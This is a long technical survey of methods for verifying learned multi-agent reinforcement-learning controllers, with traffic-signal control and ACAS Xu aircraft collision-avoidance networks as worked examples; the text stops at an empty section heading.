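# Verifying multi-agent reinforcement learning controllers in critical infrastructure

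## Learned controllers in infrastructure and what it means to verify them

Critical infrastructure is the equipment and networks that supply essential services such as electricity, water and transport. Automatic controllers have run much of it for decades, using rules that engineers wrote by hand. In reinforcement learning, a program instead learns the rules by trying actions, usually in a simulation, receiving a numerical reward for the results, and adjusting a neural network so that later actions earn more reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several controllers that act on the same physical system, such as those for the inverters on a power line or the aircraft in one piece of airspace.

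Nobody can tell from a learned controller's weights what it will do in a situation that never came up in training. Verification is the attempt to find out, by mathematical proof where possible and by weaker methods otherwise. Researchers use the word for claims of very different strength. Many concern safety in an idealized model, but an operator also needs to know whether service will continue after something breaks.

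### A row of traffic signals

Zhongzheng East Road in Taoyuan, Taiwan, has five signalized intersections a short distance apart. In *A Robust and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Traffic Signal Control*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reproduced the road in Vissim, a simulator that models individual vehicles, and trained a controller for each intersection. Each intersection is an agent, or decision-maker, that observes which movements have a green light, how long they have had it, and how many vehicles are stopped or moving within a limited range on each approaching lane. It also receives the same readings from adjacent intersections.

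The agent's action is to add one of nine amounts, for example 0 or plus or minus 1, 2, 4 or 8 seconds, to the green time that the next phase had in the previous cycle. The policy is the rule, here a neural network, that turns the observation into the action. The reward combines travel time, waiting time, speed and the number of vehicles served. The network cannot change the yellow time, the all-red interval that clears the intersection, or the minimum and maximum green times, which the designers set.

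Each agent observes only part of the road, a condition called partial observation, and some observe less than the designers intended. *HALight* (2026), a study of signal control with missing data, lists sensor failures and patchy coverage as reasons why whole lanes can lack readings. A count of zero may mean that the lane is empty or that its detector has failed.

The policies and the traffic form a closed loop. A longer green at the first intersection sends a denser group of cars to the second, which changes what its detectors register, and a queue at the second may grow back until it blocks the first. The inputs a policy receives therefore depend on what it and its neighbours did a minute ago. Huang and colleagues trained policies on peak-hour traffic and tested them at a quieter hour. Among the policies trained with constant turning ratios (the shares of cars going left, right and straight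 on), the best cut peak travel time from 384 seconds under a fixed timetable to 250. Off-peak, policies from this group took 130 to 136 seconds per vehicle, compared with 129 for the timetable and 127 for a simple queue-based rule. Huang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the networks had in effect memorized a schedule. Randomly varying the turning ratios during training reduced the off-peak time to 124 seconds for agents that see their neighbours' readings.

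### The mathematical model

The standard description of a single learning controller is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a function that gives the probability of each next state from the present state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the system got there. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t.

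A Markov decision process has one decision-maker who sees the whole state. For a team with partial views, researchers use the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) gives the usual definition. The system has one true state, but each agent has its own actions and observations. The next state depends on the joint action, meaning what all agents do at that step. An observation function gives the probability of what the agents will see, and the whole team receives a single reward. A solution is a joint policy, with one local policy per agent that maps that agent's history of observations and actions to its next action. History matters because the latest reading alone may not distinguish an empty lane from a broken sensor. Amato notes that policies that ignore history can perform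 arbitrarily worse than those that use it.

Going from one agent to several makes the problem much harder. Computing the best policy for a finite Markov decision process takes time polynomial in its size, but for a Dec-POMDP the worst case is essentially doubly exponential. By a rough count, an agent with two possible actions and two possible observations, acting for five steps, has about 2³² local policies, or four billion. Five such agents have about 2¹⁶⁰ joint policies, a number with 49 digits. Checking a given policy is a different task from finding the best one, but verification also has to deal with this multiplication of agents and histories.

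### Training together and acting apart

Most MARL systems avoid part of this difficulty through centralized training with decentralized execution. During training, a second network called a critic receives data from all agents and estimates how good the joint situation is, which the learning algorithm uses to correct each agent's policy. The engineers then discard the critic, and each agent acts on its own observations. Huang and colleagues trained their signals this way. Amato remarks that nobody has formally defined the approach, and counts as centralized training any use of information that the agents will lack in operation. Execution can also be only partly decentralized. The Taoyuan signals use their neighbours' readings when they act, so a broken link changes the policy's input.

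A single controller can command all the agents, but its action space grows exponentially with their number. Alternatively, each agent can learn separately. *A Semi Centralized Training Decentralized Execution Architecture for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines the two approaches by training traffic signals region by region, partly to avoid relying on a single learning server.

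An infrastructure operator may be unable to centralize the data. Ding and Pournaras (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Critical Infrastructures*, give the example of smart grids, where microgrids and substations belong to different parties and detailed operating data are sensitive or expensive to collect. They concede that the constraint is weaker for traffic signals. European Union law adds some pressure against pooling data. The recitals of *Directive (EU) 2022/2557* (2022), on the resilience of critical entities, call for prudence in exchanging sensitive information, but this is not a ban on pooling it. The directive's operative clause on confidential information, Article 1(4), covers exchange with the Commission and other authorities, not between operators.

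*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that centralized training usually happens in a simulator, so operators would have to share a model of their equipment rather than a live stream of measurements. This also makes the obstacle smaller than it first looks, but a model accurate enough to train on, let alone to prove anything with, contains much of the information they wanted to keep private.

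### Five kinds of evidence

Suppose the city wants assurance that no queue on the road will ever back up into the intersection behind it. A precise statement of that requirement is a specification. Five kinds of evidence might help establish whether it holds.

The narrowest form of verification is a proof about one network output. The analyst chooses a set X of inputs, such as every reading with 20 to 24 vehicles on the main approach, and a set Y of unwanted outputs, such as any cut in that approach's green. A tool then shows that no input in X leads to an output in Y. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, call this step-wise verification and judge its tools the most mature in the field. Such a proof lets the city say that the network never makes this choice for inputs in X, but not that queues stay short, because the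 proof does not model traffic. A policy can behave acceptably at every step and still cause a failure as small errors add up.

A proof about the closed loop also uses a plant model, the mathematical description of how the physical system responds. It covers whole trajectories, showing that the system never enters an unsafe state from any starting state in a given set. This is the guarantee the city wanted, but it holds only in the model. If cars arrive faster than the model allows, the proof no longer applies. Such a proof also takes much more computation, because uncertainty about the state grows with each simulated step. Marzari and colleagues found no standard benchmarks for proofs of this kind.

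Engineers can add a component that enforces safety at run time instead of analysing the network. A shield, for example, lets a policy take only actions proved safe in the plant model. The guarantee comes from the added component, so it still holds if the network is retrained. But it depends on the plant model and covers only the properties the component enforces. A shield that held every traffic signal at red would prevent collisions between crossing streams but would not keep traffic moving.

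A probability bound can cover larger systems than a proof can, but it doesn't give certainty. A typical bound is that spillback occurs in fewer than one hour in a thousand, with 95% confidence. The simplest way to establish this is to simulate 3,000 independent hours and observe no spillback. If the true rate were one in a thousand, that would happen only about 5% of the time, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The bound holds for conditions drawn from the same distribution as the simulated ones. Because an attacker chooses the conditions, it provides little information about the risk of spillback under attack.

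Finally, a test result, such as the travel times from Taoyuan, records what happened in particular runs. A test can prove that a failure exists by producing one, but a thousand successful tests establish success only in those thousand. To derive a probability bound from those successes, the tester must also have sampled the conditions independently from a stated distribution.

With several agents, verification can also miss failures caused by their combined actions. Marzari and colleagues formalize the multi-agent problem so that a team fails when at least one agent's own policy can violate the property, which lets analysts check the agents one by one. This works for a rule like "never cut the green below the minimum", which each signal follows or breaks on its own. It can miss spillback, which depends on what neighboring signals do together. If the road between two signals holds 15 cars,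 the first may reasonably release ten more while the second reasonably stays red for another half minute, and together they may overfill the road. Marzari and colleagues leave open when checks on single agents are enough to establish that the team is safe.

### Soundness, completeness and over-approximation

A verification method is sound if it never classifies an unsafe system as safe, provided its model of the system is correct. Soundness alone does not make a method useful, since a method that always returns "unknown" is sound. A method is complete if, given enough time, it always returns a definite yes or no.

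Most practical tools are sound because they over-approximate, computing a simpler set that contains every output the network can produce and possibly some it cannot. For example, a toy network might read a queue length scaled to lie between 0 and 1, copy it into two internal units, and output the difference between them, which is always 0. A method that tracks only the range of each unit gives each unit a range of 0 to 1, so it bounds the difference between −1 and 1. If outputs above 0.3 are unsafe, this range overlaps the unsafe set, and the tool cannot decide whether the network is safe, even though it is.

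The usual remedy is to split the inputs into pieces. With four pieces of width 0.25, the computed difference in each lies between −0.25 and 0.25, so the overlap disappears and the proof succeeds. Systematic splitting of this kind can make a sound method complete for common types of network. The drawback is the number of pieces, since splitting each input into four produces about a trillion for a network with 20 inputs.

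Such an analysis has three possible results. If the computed range and the unsafe set do not overlap, the network is safe for those inputs. If the range lies wholly inside the unsafe set, every one of those inputs leads to an unsafe output. If the range lies only partly inside the unsafe set, the result is undecided. The definition in the survey by Marzari and colleagues tests only whether the range lies wholly inside the unsafe set, so a negative answer does not prove safety.

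Mapping all the inputs on which a policy fails can take much longer with an exact method than with an approximate one. In the survey's comparison of tools for this task, the exact method took 6,352 seconds on one collision-avoidance benchmark, while an approximate method found 91% of the failing region in 13 seconds.

### Robustness and resilience

A system is robust if it keeps operating acceptably under a stated range of disturbances. *On the Definition of Cyber-Physical Resilience in Power Systems* (2015) emphasizes that robustness is relative to "a given set of disturbances". For example, a grid that meets the N-1 criterion survives the loss of any one component, but the criterion does not guarantee that it survives the loss of three. The paper also warns that making a network highly robust to one set of disturbances makes it more fragile to others.

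Resilience has no agreed definition. European Union law defines it broadly, as an operator's ability to prevent an incident, withstand and limit its effects, and recover from it. ENTSO-E, Europe's association of grid operators, defines it by the extent, severity and duration of the degradation after an event, as quoted in *Energy Security and Resilience* (2025). Under the stricter definition in *Resilience basins of complex systems* (2021), a system that limits its decline but does not recover is not resilient. Here, resilience means both keeping essential service through a disruption and recovering afterwards.

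A learned controller can have the first property and lack the second. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained two small quadrotors to fly to a shared goal among obstacles. With more and larger obstacles than in training they still arrived, with minor collisions. Then the experimenters removed the disturbance and started the pair from the kind of position in which a disturbance might leave them, close to the goal. One quadrotor accelerated too hard and overshot, and both struggled to settle, because in training they had always started farther away. (The paper's appendix has the headings of its two case studies the wrong way round, and files this one under "resilient but non-robust".)

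Proving that a system is resilient requires stating resilience as a formula. *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2022) does this in signal temporal logic (STL), a language for statements about quantities that change over time. Let φ be the desired condition, such as that no approach to an intersection has more than 20 waiting vehicles. The system is resilient if, after a violation, φ becomes true again within a time α and then stays true for at least a time β. The ordinary safety property "φ always holds" cannot express this, because it counts any violation, however brief, as failure.

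The formula also yields a score. If α is 15 minutes and β is an hour, a queue that clears after 10 minutes and stays clear for 90 beats the two limits by 5 and 30 minutes. The score would be the same whether the queue had peaked at 25 vehicles or at 250, because the formula doesn't limit how long the queue can grow before it clears. Limiting the peak requires a second condition, such as "the queue never exceeds 40 vehicles".

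### Four questions to put to any result

These definitions reduce to four questions that one can put to a proof or a test of any controller:

1. Which disruptions does the result cover?
2. How far may service fall while they last?
3. How soon must service recover, and for how long must it then hold?
4. Does the result survive the loss of an agent or of a communication link?

An answer to the first question for one type of disruption does not extend to other types. Li and colleagues trained teams on 18 tasks, including traffic signal and voltage control tasks built from real-world data, and evaluated them in 82,620 experiments with 13 kinds of disturbance. How well a team withstood false observations poorly predicted how well it withstood faulty actions or a changed environment. Small disturbances to all agents and a large disturbance to one agent also gave largely unrelated results, which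 bears on the fourth question. The teams that performed best in normal operation also tended to be the most robust and resilient under mild disturbances, but this link weakened as the disturbances grew. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) offers a finer way to state coverage by counting how many deviations from the intended actions it takes to make a strategy fail.

Li and colleagues measure resilience by letting a disturbance push the system into a bad state, removing the disturbance, and adding up the expected reward from there. This total does not distinguish a deep, short failure from a shallow, long one, so it cannot be used to answer the second and third questions. Because the disturbance ends before the count begins, the test also cannot show whether a team recovers while one of its members is still missing.

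*Logic-Driven Semantic Communication for Resilient Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) keeps the two time limits for teams of agents but defines recovery as the moment when every agent again takes an individually optimal action. This definition does not suit infrastructure well, because traffic can flow smoothly even when one signal's action is suboptimal, and can jam when every signal does what looks best locally.

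### The case for fully decentralized learning

In July 2026 Ding and Pournaras argued that work on critical infrastructure should shift from centralized training to fully decentralized learning, which they call a promising but conditional foundation for resilience. In their preferred scheme, each agent learns from its own observations, actions and rewards. It periodically exchanges what it has learned with a few neighbours, typically as network weights rather than raw data, and blends what they send into its own policy, for example by a weighted average. They see four advantages. The scheme scales because no single computer has to process the whole system, it respects the privacy and autonomy of the parties, and it has no central point whose failure or capture would disable the whole system. Agents that learn in a shared environment also adapt to one another's behaviour, so when an incident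 at one intersection diverts traffic, the neighbouring signals can adjust.

Ding and Pournaras attach conditions to this scheme. Agents need a way to assign credit, meaning to work out whose actions caused a result. A traffic signal that clears its own queue by flooding the next intersection earns a good local reward, and without a central critic it has little means of detecting the harm. Agents also need to communicate in order to learn as well as to coordinate, but their links have limited bandwidth and may fail during the disruption they are meant to handle. Ding and Pournaras also ask for safe fallback behaviour when learning or communication becomes unreliable, such as smaller policy updates or a temporary switch to conservative control, and for benchmarks that include controller failures and malicious attacks.

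Ding and Pournaras argue from structure. They don't verify or test any controller, and they don't answer any of the four questions with measurements. Their point about privacy seems the strongest. Their point about central failure is weaker than it looks against centralized training with decentralized execution, because those agents also act without a central controller once trained. Losing the training server would stop them from learning anything new, but the signals would keep running.

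Continued learning also conflicts with verification, and the argument does not resolve this. A proof about a network holds for one fixed set of weights. Agents that keep learning in operation, which lets them adapt after a disruption, change those weights with every update, and each change voids the proof. Through the averaging step, a faulty or hostile agent's weights can also affect its neighbours' policies. Run-time enforcement avoids the problem of voided proofs because a shield does not depend on the policy behind it, but it needs a plant model that is still accurate after the disruption.

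## Aircraft collision avoidance: checking a single policy network

Much of what researchers know about proving properties of policy networks comes from 45 small networks that advise an unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft approaches. Their weights are public and fixed, so other groups can try to repeat any proof about them.

### From a decision table to 45 networks

The networks are an early research prototype of ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of the ACAS X family of collision avoidance systems. Once a second, ACAS Xu takes in seven quantities: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to the intruder, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time left until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. It then issues one of five advisories to the aircraft that carries it (the ownship): clear of conflict, a weak left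 or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), or a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second).

The advisories do not come from trial-and-error learning. The designers wrote down a Markov decision process with known transition probabilities and solved it by dynamic programming, which computes the score Q of each advisory a in each state s from the scores of the states that can follow:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

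R is the immediate reward, which penalizes collisions and needless alerts, and T is the probability that state s′ comes next. The sum runs over all next states s′ and the maximum over all next advisories a′. Repeating the update until the scores stop changing produces a table, and the best advisory in any state is the one with the highest score.

The full table needs hundreds of gigabytes. After engineers removed grid points where the scores vary smoothly, the remaining 600 million scores still took up more than 2 gigabytes. A table for older avionics computers should stay below about 120 megabytes, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) therefore used supervised learning to train neural networks to imitate the table, using its scores as the correct outputs. They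 put the heaviest penalty on errors that could change which advisory scores best. A network trained with this penalty reproduced 90 to 94% of the table's turn advisories, compared with 72 to 74% for one trained with ordinary squared error.

One large network fitted into 2.4 megabytes but took 50 times as long to run as the table. Julian and colleagues replaced it with 45 small ones, one for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. Each small network needs only the other five quantities as inputs. In 10 million simulated encounters, near mid-air collisions occurred in 1.451 of every 10,000 encounters with the final networks and 1.472 with the table, a difference too small to mean much. The networks reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often than the table did.

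A verification tool uses only a network's weights, so it doesn't matter whether they came from imitation or from reinforcement learning. The ACAS Xu networks have the form of a reinforcement-learning policy, with a state as input and a score for each action as output, and they are small enough for early tools to handle. VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools, has used them for years. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists them at 13,000 parameters and 5 inputs, compared with 138 million parameters and 150,000 inputs for an image classifier. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2026 edition still included them, with 186 tests and a limit of 116 seconds for each.

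### The one-step problem

A one-step proof shows that no input in a region X leads to an output in an unsafe set Y. Most tools search for an input in X that does. If they find one, the analyst can inspect this counterexample. If they prove that none exists, the property holds.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) wrote ten such properties for the ACAS Xu networks in *Reluplex*, and later tools have used them too. The third covers an intruder straight ahead. X contains every input in which the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of dead ahead, and flying almost directly at the ownship, with the ownship's speed at least 980 feet per second and the intruder's at least 960. Y contains every output in which clear of conflict (doing nothing) gets the best score, which in these networks is the lowest, the reverse of the convention above. The property holds if,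 for every input in X, the network gives some turn a better score than clear of conflict.

### A two-unit network worked by hand

A network with one input and two hidden units is enough to show how the main methods differ. Let its output be y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1, where ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The output is the absolute value of x, so it never exceeds 1. Suppose outputs of 1.5 or more are unsafe.

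Interval bounds put ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each between 0 and 1, so the upper bound on y is 2. The resulting range for y overlaps the unsafe set, so the check is inconclusive. Reaching y = 2 would require x = 1 in one unit and x = −1 in the other, which is impossible because both units receive the same x.

Splitting the inputs at x = 0 gives two cases. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(−x) outputs 0, so y = x, which is at most 1. For x between −1 and 0, ReLU(x) outputs 0, so y = −x, which is also at most 1. These cases cover every input, so the network is safe. One split is enough here because each ReLU is always on or always off on each side of zero, which makes the network linear there.

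Linear bounds avoid the split. Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(x) lies on or below the line joining its endpoints, so ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2. Likewise, ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding the two bounds cancels x and gives y ≤ 1. Linear bounds work here because, unlike intervals, they preserve how each unit depends on the input.

The lower bound depends on a choice of slope for each unit. The line αx lies under ReLU(x) for any slope α between 0 and 1, so y ≥ (α₁ − α₂)x. Slopes of 1 and 0 give only y ≥ −1, while equal slopes give y ≥ 0, which is exact. Good slopes are not obvious in a network with hundreds of units, so the tools search for them.

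### Constraint solving

A constraint solver searches directly for a counterexample. For the toy network, it looks for values that satisfy −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, u = ReLU(x), v = ReLU(−x), y = u + v and y ≥ 1.5. Without the two ReLU conditions, this would be a linear program, which the standard simplex algorithm solves quickly. Reluplex extends simplex by letting ReLU conditions fail temporarily and then repairing them.

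It might start from x = 0 and u = v = 0.75. But ReLU(0) is 0, so u is wrong. Moving x to 0.75 repairs u and leaves v wrong, because v must now be 0, and then y is only 0.75. When the repairs to one unit reach a limit (five in the ACAS Xu experiments), the solver splits the problem into a case with the unit on and a case with it off. Both cases here force y to be at most 1, which contradicts y ≥ 1.5, so no counterexample exists. If the unsafe set were y ≥ 0.5 instead, repairs alone would reach the counterexample x = 0.5 without any split. Katz and colleagues work through that version in detail. (They write that the output of this network always equals its input, which is true only when x is not negative.)

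Splitting makes the problem hard. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU units, so a solver that tried every combination of on and off would face 2³⁰⁰ cases. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete by building logical formulas out of ReLU units. For example, the expression 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)) equals 1 if at least one of the three inputs is 1, and 0 if all are 0. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore quickly solve Boolean satisfiability, for which nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case.

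ACAS Xu was much easier to verify than the worst case. Tighter bounds on the units showed that many were always on or always off, and splitting about a tenth of the units into on and off cases often settled the rest. With a four-hour limit, Reluplex solved all eight simple test queries, each in 93 seconds or less, while the best of five general-purpose solvers solved three.

The ten properties took longer, and the results were mixed:

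- Properties three and four, which rule out clear of conflict when an intruder is close and directly ahead, held on all 42 networks tested.
- The first property, which limits the score of clear of conflict when the intruder is distant and much slower, held on 41 networks after about 110 hours of computing. The other four timed out.
- Four of the six properties that concern a single network held, and one timed out. The last of the six failed, and the counterexample exposed a disagreement with the original table that simulations had also shown.
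- The second property, that clear of conflict should never be the worst-scoring advisory for a distant, slow intruder, failed on 35 of 36 networks.

That last failure turned out to be a fault in the specification. The networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory, and the researchers decided that this was acceptable. People still have to decide whether the property a solver checks is the right one.

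Marabou extends Reluplex and also handles convolutional networks. Marzari and colleagues class it as sound and complete, but rounding weakens such guarantees in practice. Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues say their checks on accumulated error raise confidence without guaranteeing soundness. Rounding has also been a problem for the competition. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that missed the constraints by a small tolerance, so in principle one tool could prove a property and another refute it, with both counted as correct. Under the 2026 rules described by Ladner and colleagues, only a counterexample that meets the constraints exactly in a fixed reference run can overturn another tool's proof. The reference run also rounds its numbers, so cases very close to the boundary remain uncertain.

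### Bound propagation and branch-and-bound

Verification tools shifted from constraint solving toward methods that propagate bounds through the network layer by layer. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) divides such a tool into a propagator and a partitioner. The propagator bounds the network's outputs over a set of inputs, using intervals (fast but loose) or linear bounds (slower but tighter). The partitioner splits the input set into smaller pieces when the bounds are too loose to give an answer. Together they form branch-and-bound, in which the tool computes bounds, discards the pieces proved safe, splits the rest and repeats.

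The tool alpha-beta-CROWN won the competition in 2025 and came first of 13 in 2026. It applies linear bounds like those in the hand example and tunes their slopes by gradient ascent (the "alpha" in its name). The "beta" method feeds the consequences of each split back into the bounds, so fixing one unit as off also tightens the estimates for others. Most of this arithmetic runs in parallel on graphics processors. For smaller networks, the tool can also pass the problem to an exact optimizer, so the two families of methods now overlap.

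A tool can split either the inputs or the state of individual units. Splitting inputs suits ACAS Xu, which has only five. PyRAT, a French tool that came third in both years, splits the inputs of small networks and the ReLU units of larger ones. Infrastructure controllers may have many more inputs than ACAS Xu, since they may read hundreds of measurements. Kaulen and colleagues describe a competition benchmark from the power sector in which networks predict generator settings for a grid. These networks have between 22 and 402 inputs.

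A tool in the competition can answer "holds" without proving the property. SobolBox samples inputs and can report that a property holds with high confidence, an approach its developer acknowledges is unsound. The scoring discourages guesses by deducting 150 points for a wrong answer and awarding 10 for a right one.

Marzari and colleagues compared the tools on ACAS Xu and on policies actually trained with reinforcement learning. Many tools ran at similar speeds on the first ACAS Xu property, but bound propagation outperformed exact solvers on the learned policies as the number of queries grew. This suggests that success on ACAS Xu alone is a weak predictor of a tool's performance on other controllers.

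The survey sorts methods by whether their guarantee is formal or probabilistic, whether they cover one decision or many, and how strong the guarantee is. It also rates how easily each method can be applied to a trained policy without modifying the policy. Nearly all of the methods in its overview cover a single decision. Only three cover several steps, and two of those give probabilistic guarantees.

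### Mapping the inputs that fail

A counterexample is a single unsafe input, but an engineer who wants to retrain a network or know where a backup controller must take over needs the whole region of inputs that lead to unsafe outputs. Computing that region exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula rather than finding one.

Marzari and colleagues report results for several methods on this task. VCAS is a collision avoidance network for vertical manoeuvres, and Dubin's rejoin is a formation-flying task. Coverage is the share of the unsafe region that a method finds, and error is apparently the share of the method's answer that lies outside that region.

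| Network | Method | Coverage | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 90.48% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| Dubin's rejoin | PREMAP | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| Dubin's rejoin | ε-ProVe | 85.02% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| Dubin's rejoin | RF-ProVe | 90.08% | 0.3% | 66 s |

RF-ProVe, a probabilistic method, is about 21,000 times as fast as the exact method on VCAS. Most of that gain is possible without a probabilistic method. PREMAP, which approximates the region with bounds, is about 500 times as fast as the exact method with no error, because it leaves out the last tenth of the region. Sampling adds a further factor of about 40. On the harder formation task, RF-ProVe is both faster and more thorough than PREMAP.

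A map that covers 90% of the network's failures is useful for retraining, but it doesn't justify trusting the network outside the map, because the remaining 10% of failures are there.

Measuring how likely a violation is can also defeat the standard methods. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) bounds the probability of a violation on ACAS Xu networks, and there a branch-and-bound baseline ran out of time on every instance. (The paper states the second property as a ban on clear of conflict being the best advisory, where the original bans it from being the worst, so its results do not transfer to the original.)

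### From correct advisories to safe flights

The third property, which held on every network tested, covers aircraft that approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more and are at most 1,800 feet apart, so they will meet in less than a second. In that time, the strongest available turn moves the ownship about 22 feet sideways. The networks provably advise a turn, but if the aircraft are at the same altitude, a near-collision follows anyway. Whether they survive depends on advisories issued much earlier, which this property does not cover.

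Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked whole flights using a plant model that favors the network. Both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. The ownship has perfect sensors and follows every advisory exactly and at once. An encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, the limit of the system's range, and fails if they come within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation. The model checks for this once a second.

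Most closed-loop methods compute forwards from the starting states, and their bounds loosen at every step because, as Everett explains, an over-approximated output becomes part of the next input. Bak and Tran worked backwards from the collisions. They divided all the near-collision states into about 1.27 million small sets by position, speeds, heading, previous advisory and vertical motion. For each set, they computed exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier under a given advisory. They then ran the networks on those earlier states, rounded to a grid, and kept only the states in which the networks would have issued that advisory. They repeated this until no earlier states remained, which proves that the system can't reach that collision, or until the search reached a valid starting state.

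Rounding the states turns an infinite set of inputs into a finite list, so the method only has to run the networks, not analyse their layers. However, a proof covers only the rounded system, not the original. Whenever the search found a path to a collision, Bak and Tran replayed the encounter on the original networks without rounding, and refined the grid if no collision occurred.

The search found real collisions in less than a minute. In one, the intruder comes from behind at about 1,200 km/h while the ownship flies at about 125 km/h and is already moving clear of its path. The networks then advise right turns for most of a minute, which bring the ownship back in front of the intruder, and the aircraft pass 254 feet apart. The near-collision would not have happened without the system. The average collision rate used to evaluate such systems can hide cases like this, because the system prevents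 more collisions than it causes.

Few intruders fly at nearly the speed of sound, so one might dismiss that case as exotic. Another of the four published encounters is harder to dismiss. Here the intruder flies at about 430 km/h and the ownship at about 120 km/h, and the encounter lasts 159 seconds. A few seconds before the end, the intruder crosses directly behind the ownship, where the angle that describes its position jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. The advisory changes at that moment from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. Bak and Tran think the jump is the likely cause of the collision. (The mildest of the four encounters misses the 500-foot limit by less than two feet.)

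Random testing is poor at finding such cases. Bak and Tran also simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters. With both aircraft at the same altitude, each batch contained 17 near-collisions on average. With the vertical gap closing during the encounter, the average was 0.07, because the timing also has to be right. Across 150 million runs, the intruder was flying at 927 feet per second (about 1,020 km/h) or faster in every same-altitude near-collision, and the simulations never produced the encounter at 430 km/h.

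They did prove the rounded system safe for one range of ownship speeds. At 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the ownship never comes too close to an intruder flying at any speed in the permitted range. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. But 1,000 feet per second is about 1,100 km/h, faster than an airliner cruises, so the proof does not cover most unmanned aircraft. An operator who wanted the guarantee would also have to install the rounding step in the aircraft.

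An earlier analysis of a simpler horizontal system, with both aircraft's speeds fixed, took 227 hours of processor time. At the same speeds, Bak and Tran's method proved the rounded ACAS Xu system safe in 61 seconds on a machine with 128 virtual processors, or about two hours of processor time. However, the earlier method could allow for sensor error, imprecise turns and pilot delay, which Bak and Tran do not model.

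One-step tools can also serve as a component in a closed-loop analysis. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, start from a model in which the aircraft's motion is partly random. (The lead author is Sydney Katz, not the Guy Katz of Reluplex.) They cut the state space into cells and use a network verifier to find every advisory that the network could issue somewhere in each cell. The probability of a collision from a cell is then at most

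P(c) = max over possible advisories a of Σ T(c′ | c, a) P(c′)

where T is the probability of moving from cell c to cell c′, assigned so that each random outcome leads to the worst cell it could reach. Cells that contain a collision have P = 1. The result never understates the risk in the model, though it may overstate it badly where cells are large. To limit this, the method splits cells in which the network could issue more than one advisory. The output is a probability for each starting cell, which is more useful to an operator than a verdict of "unsafe" triggered by an event that almost never happens. It depends, of course, on having the right probabilities for how aircraft move.

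The closed-loop results provide little evidence about resilience. Bak and Tran assume that nothing breaks, and their networks still fail. They also assume that the intruder flies straight whatever the ownship does. If both aircraft used the networks, each aircraft's turns would change the other's inputs, and proofs about [several learned agents](#) would have to cover all their policies at once. Julian and colleagues ran a single 80-second simulation, from one set of starting positions, in which ten aircraft all used the networks. None came within 5,564 feet of another, although a few reversed their turns as new conflicts arose.

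## Several aircraft or drones: proofs about agents that react to one another

Methods for proving that aircraft with learned policies never collide with one another grew out of work on a single learned controller in a closed loop. Many still assume that no other aircraft reacts to the one being verified.

### Forwards from the starting states

A forward analysis starts with a set of possible states, usually a box that gives a range for each position and speed. At each step, the tool bounds the network's output over the box, for example by bound propagation. It then applies the plant model to the box and the output range to get a new box, which contains every state the system could reach one step later and is the input to the next step. If no box touches the unsafe region in T steps, the system is safe for T steps.

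The boxes tend to grow faster than the true sets inside them. Suppose an aircraft is offset sideways from its route by x, and at each step the policy adds a correction u = −x/2, making the new offset x + u. If x starts between −1 and 1, the true offset after one step lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A tool that tracks only ranges puts u between −0.5 and 0.5 but doesn't track how u depends on x, so it adds the two ranges and gets −1.5 to 1.5. Each further step halves the true range and multiplies the computed one by 1.5. After five steps, the aircraft is within about 0.03 of its route, while the computed range is −7.6 to 7.6.

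Linear bounds would be exact here, but with a real network they are somewhat loose, and the error builds up from step to step. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) describes two ways to cover T steps. The analyst can repeat the one-step calculation T times, as above, or chain T copies of the loop together and bound the whole chain at once. The choice is a trade-off between computing time and the tightness of the bounds.

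### Backwards from the collision

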